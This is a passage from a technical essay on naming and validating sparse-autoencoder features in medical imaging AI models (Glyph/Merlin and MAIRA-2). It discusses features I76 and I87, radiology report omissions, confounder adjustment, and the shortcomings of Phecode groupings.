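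Omission rates vary widely. *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening*, a study of chest CTs in Australia and Canada, found that reports omitted vertebral fractures for 43 of 155 people (27.7%) and coronary calcification for 32 of 705 (4.7%). By the formula, a perfect fracture feature would score about 78% on such reports, and a perfect calcification feature about 96%. Both findings already have standard names, so adding vocabulary terms wouldn't raise these scores.

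Holland and colleagues conclude that radiologists don't consistently document nearly half of the predictive image features. A feature can fail a test because radiologists leave it out of their reports, because its name was badly chosen, or because it responds to several unrelated things. Someone has to look at the scans to tell these causes apart.

### The features of MAIRA-2

An earlier study of a radiology model had much less success with naming. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) examined MAIRA-2, which writes chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features and had OpenAI's GPT-4o name and test nearly all of them. Like Glyph's judge, GPT-4o read only text. Only 288 features (1.8%) reached an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from random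 guessing on a balanced test.

The difference between accuracy and F1 doesn't explain the gap between 1.8% and 52.5%. The two measures are equal when a judge marks exactly half of a balanced set, as Glyph's instructions require. MAIRA-2's judge found most of the activating examples but also marked many non-activating ones. On a balanced set, a judge with perfect recall and 60% precision gets an F1 of 0.75 but an accuracy of only 67%, so MAIRA-2's threshold could be the easier one to reach.

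The choice of which features to test probably matters more. Bouzid and colleagues tested almost every feature, while Glyph tested only those that predict disease. The features also differ in scope. MAIRA-2's are active on single tokens, mostly in text, whereas a Glyph feature describes a whole scan, report or set of laboratory results. Some of the best-scoring MAIRA-2 features are about how radiologists write. One responds to the word "however" (F1 of 0.93), and another to notes saying that a doctor received the findings by telephone (0.86). These features have no clinical term and don't need one, so counting them as coverage gaps would be a mistake.

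Many of the names were also vague or repeated. Seventeen features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50. Even among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85, the researchers saw seven apparent repeats, such as two features for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

Another check on a feature's name was to add its decoder vector while MAIRA-2 wrote its report. In one example, adding the vector for pleural effusion introduced a small effusion into the report, but also atelectasis, which often accompanies it. For every feature, adding the vector changed only the intended content in at most 11.3% of reports. The telephone feature had a high F1, but adding its vector caused unrelated changes in more than half of reports and almost none of the intended changes.

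### I76 and the distended bowel

Glyph's feature I76 failed the report-based test. Holland and colleagues noticed it because its activation was close to that of many laboratory features, including those for inflammation and albumin, and because it predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. Radiologists who looked at the scans saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The link to infection makes medical sense because bacteria can escape from an obstructed bowel into the rest of the body.

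Vocabularies already cover much of this. ICD-10, for instance, groups bowel obstruction and paralysis of the bowel under K56. If the radiologists are right about I76, the gap is in the reports rather than the vocabularies.

However, severely distended bowel is an important finding, so radiologists are unlikely to have left it out often. They may have described it under several names, such as "ileus", "obstruction" and "dilated loops after surgery", so that Gemini did not recognize them as the same finding. Reading the reports of the activating scans and counting the mentions would show whether this happened.

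Radiologists' recognition of a feature also needs a test, because those who open its activating scans know that there is something to find. They could instead receive 20 scans that activate the feature and 20 that don't, in random order, and sort them by whether the bowel is distended. This would be the detection test with images in place of reports, so omissions in the reports couldn't affect it.

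Reports can also name a finding without recording its extent. Holland and colleagues combined five image features for hardened or calcified arteries, and separately combined seven report features for the same conditions. After adjustment for cardiovascular risk factors, higher activation of the image group still predicted higher odds of dementia (odds ratio 1.41), but higher activation of the report group did not (0.93). A plausible reason is that "atherosclerosis" in a report covers anything from a few specks of calcium to severe disease, while the image features reflect its extent.

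### I87, which predicts 96 diseases

Feature I87 predicts 96 of the 141 outcomes, more than any other feature, and those 96 span all 11 disease groups. Of these associations, 91 held in other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic. Its label in Glyph is "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", which links it to the liver and bile ducts but doesn't describe the pattern.

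The feature correlates with previous gallbladder removal and, more weakly, with cirrhosis, high pressure in the portal vein and liver transplantation. Holland and colleagues masked small cubes in 15 strongly activating scans and recorded how far the activation fell, to find which parts of the scan activate the feature. The most important regions were the portal and splenic veins, the spleen, the liver and the duodenum.

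They also asked whether known risk factors explain the predictions. Their model for an outcome $Y$ is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid T, W) = \theta T + r(W)$$

where $T$ is the feature's activation, $W$ contains age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features that predict the outcome, and $r$ is a flexible function learned from the data. The adjusted odds ratio is $e^\theta$. I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations, while the ascites feature I21 lost 54 of its 68.

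This adjustment leaves out any feature whose correlation with the tested one is 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for another version of the same finding. The rule can also exclude a different condition that helps explain the result. For a feature that detects an enlarged spleen, it excluded liver disease (correlation 0.46). The spleen feature still predicted liver cancer, but the link weakened when the researchers added cirrhosis and related liver findings to the adjustment by hand.

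For I87, Holland and colleagues therefore also compared patients with and without cirrhosis, gallbladder removal and other suspected confounders. Higher activation was still associated with more heart attacks in several of these subgroups. They suggest that Merlin may have learned a pattern not yet described in medicine.

I87 may instead combine several known problems. Merlin's image vectors produced only 343 features, compared with 3,315 for the reports, so the image features may well be broader. Blankemeier and colleagues also trained Merlin to predict 1,692 disease categories from each scan. A direction that raises many of these predictions at once in very sick patients would be useful for that task, even if it matched no single finding.

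### Three reasons for a missing description

| Reason | What radiologists would find in the activating scans | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No term exists | The same unfamiliar pattern in most patients | Define the pattern, then propose a term |
| A term exists, but reports omit the finding | The same familiar finding in most patients | Label the scans directly |
| The feature mixes findings | Different findings in different patients | Split the feature, or give each part its own term |

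I76 probably belongs in the second row. I87 could belong in the first or third, but its average results can't show which. If masking the portal vein lowered the activation in every patient, a single pattern would be more likely. If the spleen mattered in some patients and the duodenum in others, I87 would look like a mixture. Radiologists could also sort the activating scans into groups without knowing the patients' diagnoses. The researchers could also train an SAE with more image features to see whether I87 splits.

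A failed search does not prove that no term exists. Wu, Witschey and colleagues used a conservative comparison of wording to match 376,194 phrases from radiology reports to the part of RadLex that lists clinical findings. Only 20,307 (5.4%) matched. Most of the others are unlikely to be new to medicine, since such a comparison can miss phrases that add a size, a side or unusual wording. I87 has no description to look up, so nobody can search for a matching term, though MedConcept's rule would still have given it a name.

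### Phecodes as rival predictors

Hospitals already record diagnoses, so Holland and colleagues tested whether they could find the same associations using Phecodes instead of features. They repeated the search for the same 141 outcomes twice, once with codes recorded from 180 days before the scan to 30 days after it, and once with codes from each patient's whole history.

| | Glyph features | Recent Phecodes | Phecodes, whole history |
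|---|---|---|---|
| Significant associations | 4,463 | 7,843 | 15,274 |
| Held in other Stanford patients | 69.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| Held at the community hospital | 74.3% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Median odds ratio at discovery | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

A larger share of Glyph's associations replicated in the other Stanford patients, but Phecodes produced more associations that replicated. About 7,500 of the 15,274 Phecode associations did, or nearly half, compared with 3,095 for Glyph. The choice of outcomes also favours Glyph, because the researchers picked the diseases that the models' vectors predicted best.

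The odds ratios are harder to compare. Glyph's odds ratios are for a one-standard-deviation increase in activation. If the Phecode ratios are also per standard deviation, those for rare codes can look small even when the code is strongly associated with a later disease. A Phecode that 1% of patients have has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so if having it multiplied the odds of the disease by ten, its odds ratio per standard deviation would be only $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$. If the researchers instead compared patients with and without each code, the two sets of ratios are on different scales.

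A smaller comparison used up to ten predictors of each kind for each of 21 outcomes. In new patients, 64.8% of Glyph's associations held, compared with 54.8% for the corresponding Phecodes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

Phecodes predicted disease better than Glyph's features when the relevant information wasn't in the scan. High blood pressure isn't directly visible on CT, but for some outcomes its Phecode was a better predictor than Glyph's feature for atherosclerosis, which high blood pressure promotes. The code and the feature predict some of the same diseases but mean different things, so shared outcomes aren't enough to match a feature to a Phecode. A match would require checking whether both apply to the same patients.

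Even an apparently direct match can fail such a check. Holland and colleagues pair R85, a report feature for a cirrhotic liver and varices (swollen veins), with Phecode 571.51. Both predict liver cancer, with odds ratios of 1.64 to 2.55 for the feature and 2.03 to 2.25 for the code. But the full title of 571.51 is cirrhosis "without mention of alcohol". A cirrhotic liver can look much the same whatever the cause, so R85 will probably also be active for patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis. Those patients would count as errors if R85 were measured against this Phecode.

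### What merging 16,553 codes loses

Merlin and Glyph both use a mapping that reduces 16,553 distinct ICD codes to 1,692 Phecodes, or about ten codes per group. Merging combines codes that differ only for billing reasons and groups more patients under each disease, but it also removes distinctions that can matter for a feature.

One of these is the difference between past and present disease. *Evaluating phecodes, clinical classification software, and ICD-9-CM codes for phenome-wide association studies* describes how the makers of Phecodes reviewed the ICD-9 codes by hand, looking for related conditions in separate parts of the system, such as lung cancer and a history of lung cancer. Blankemeier and colleagues defend merging codes with the example of a past pulmonary embolism and acute pulmonary heart disease, which may look similar on a scan.

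Scans in the same group often won't look similar. For example, a group might contain 100 patients with a lung tumour and 200 whose tumour a surgeon has removed. A feature that is active for 90 of the first 100 patients and none of the other 200 has a recall of 90% for visible tumours but only 30% for the group.

Detail is also lost because each ICD-9 code can belong to only one Phecode. *Next-generation phenotyping* (Shuey, Stead and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pneumonia caused by staphylococcus. In Phecodes version 1.2, whose numbering Glyph follows, its code counts as bacterial pneumonia but not as a staphylococcus infection. A groin hernia with gangrene counts only as a hernia, although the dead tissue is the urgent part. In addition, 213 Phecodes (12%) are catch-all groups with names like "other" or "not otherwise specified", so a match to one of them reveals little about what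 the feature detects.

Some ICD-10 codes have no Phecode group. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* reports that more than 75% of ICD-10 codes have one, as do more than 90% of those that appeared in two large patient databases.

Shuey and colleagues created a newer version, phecodeX, which has 3,612 groups and lets one code belong to several. The staphylococcal pneumonia code then belongs under both headings, and the hernia code under both hernia and gangrene. Switching to phecodeX would make the comparison with Glyph's features more precise, but the features would stay the same unless someone retrained Merlin, which learned from the older groups.
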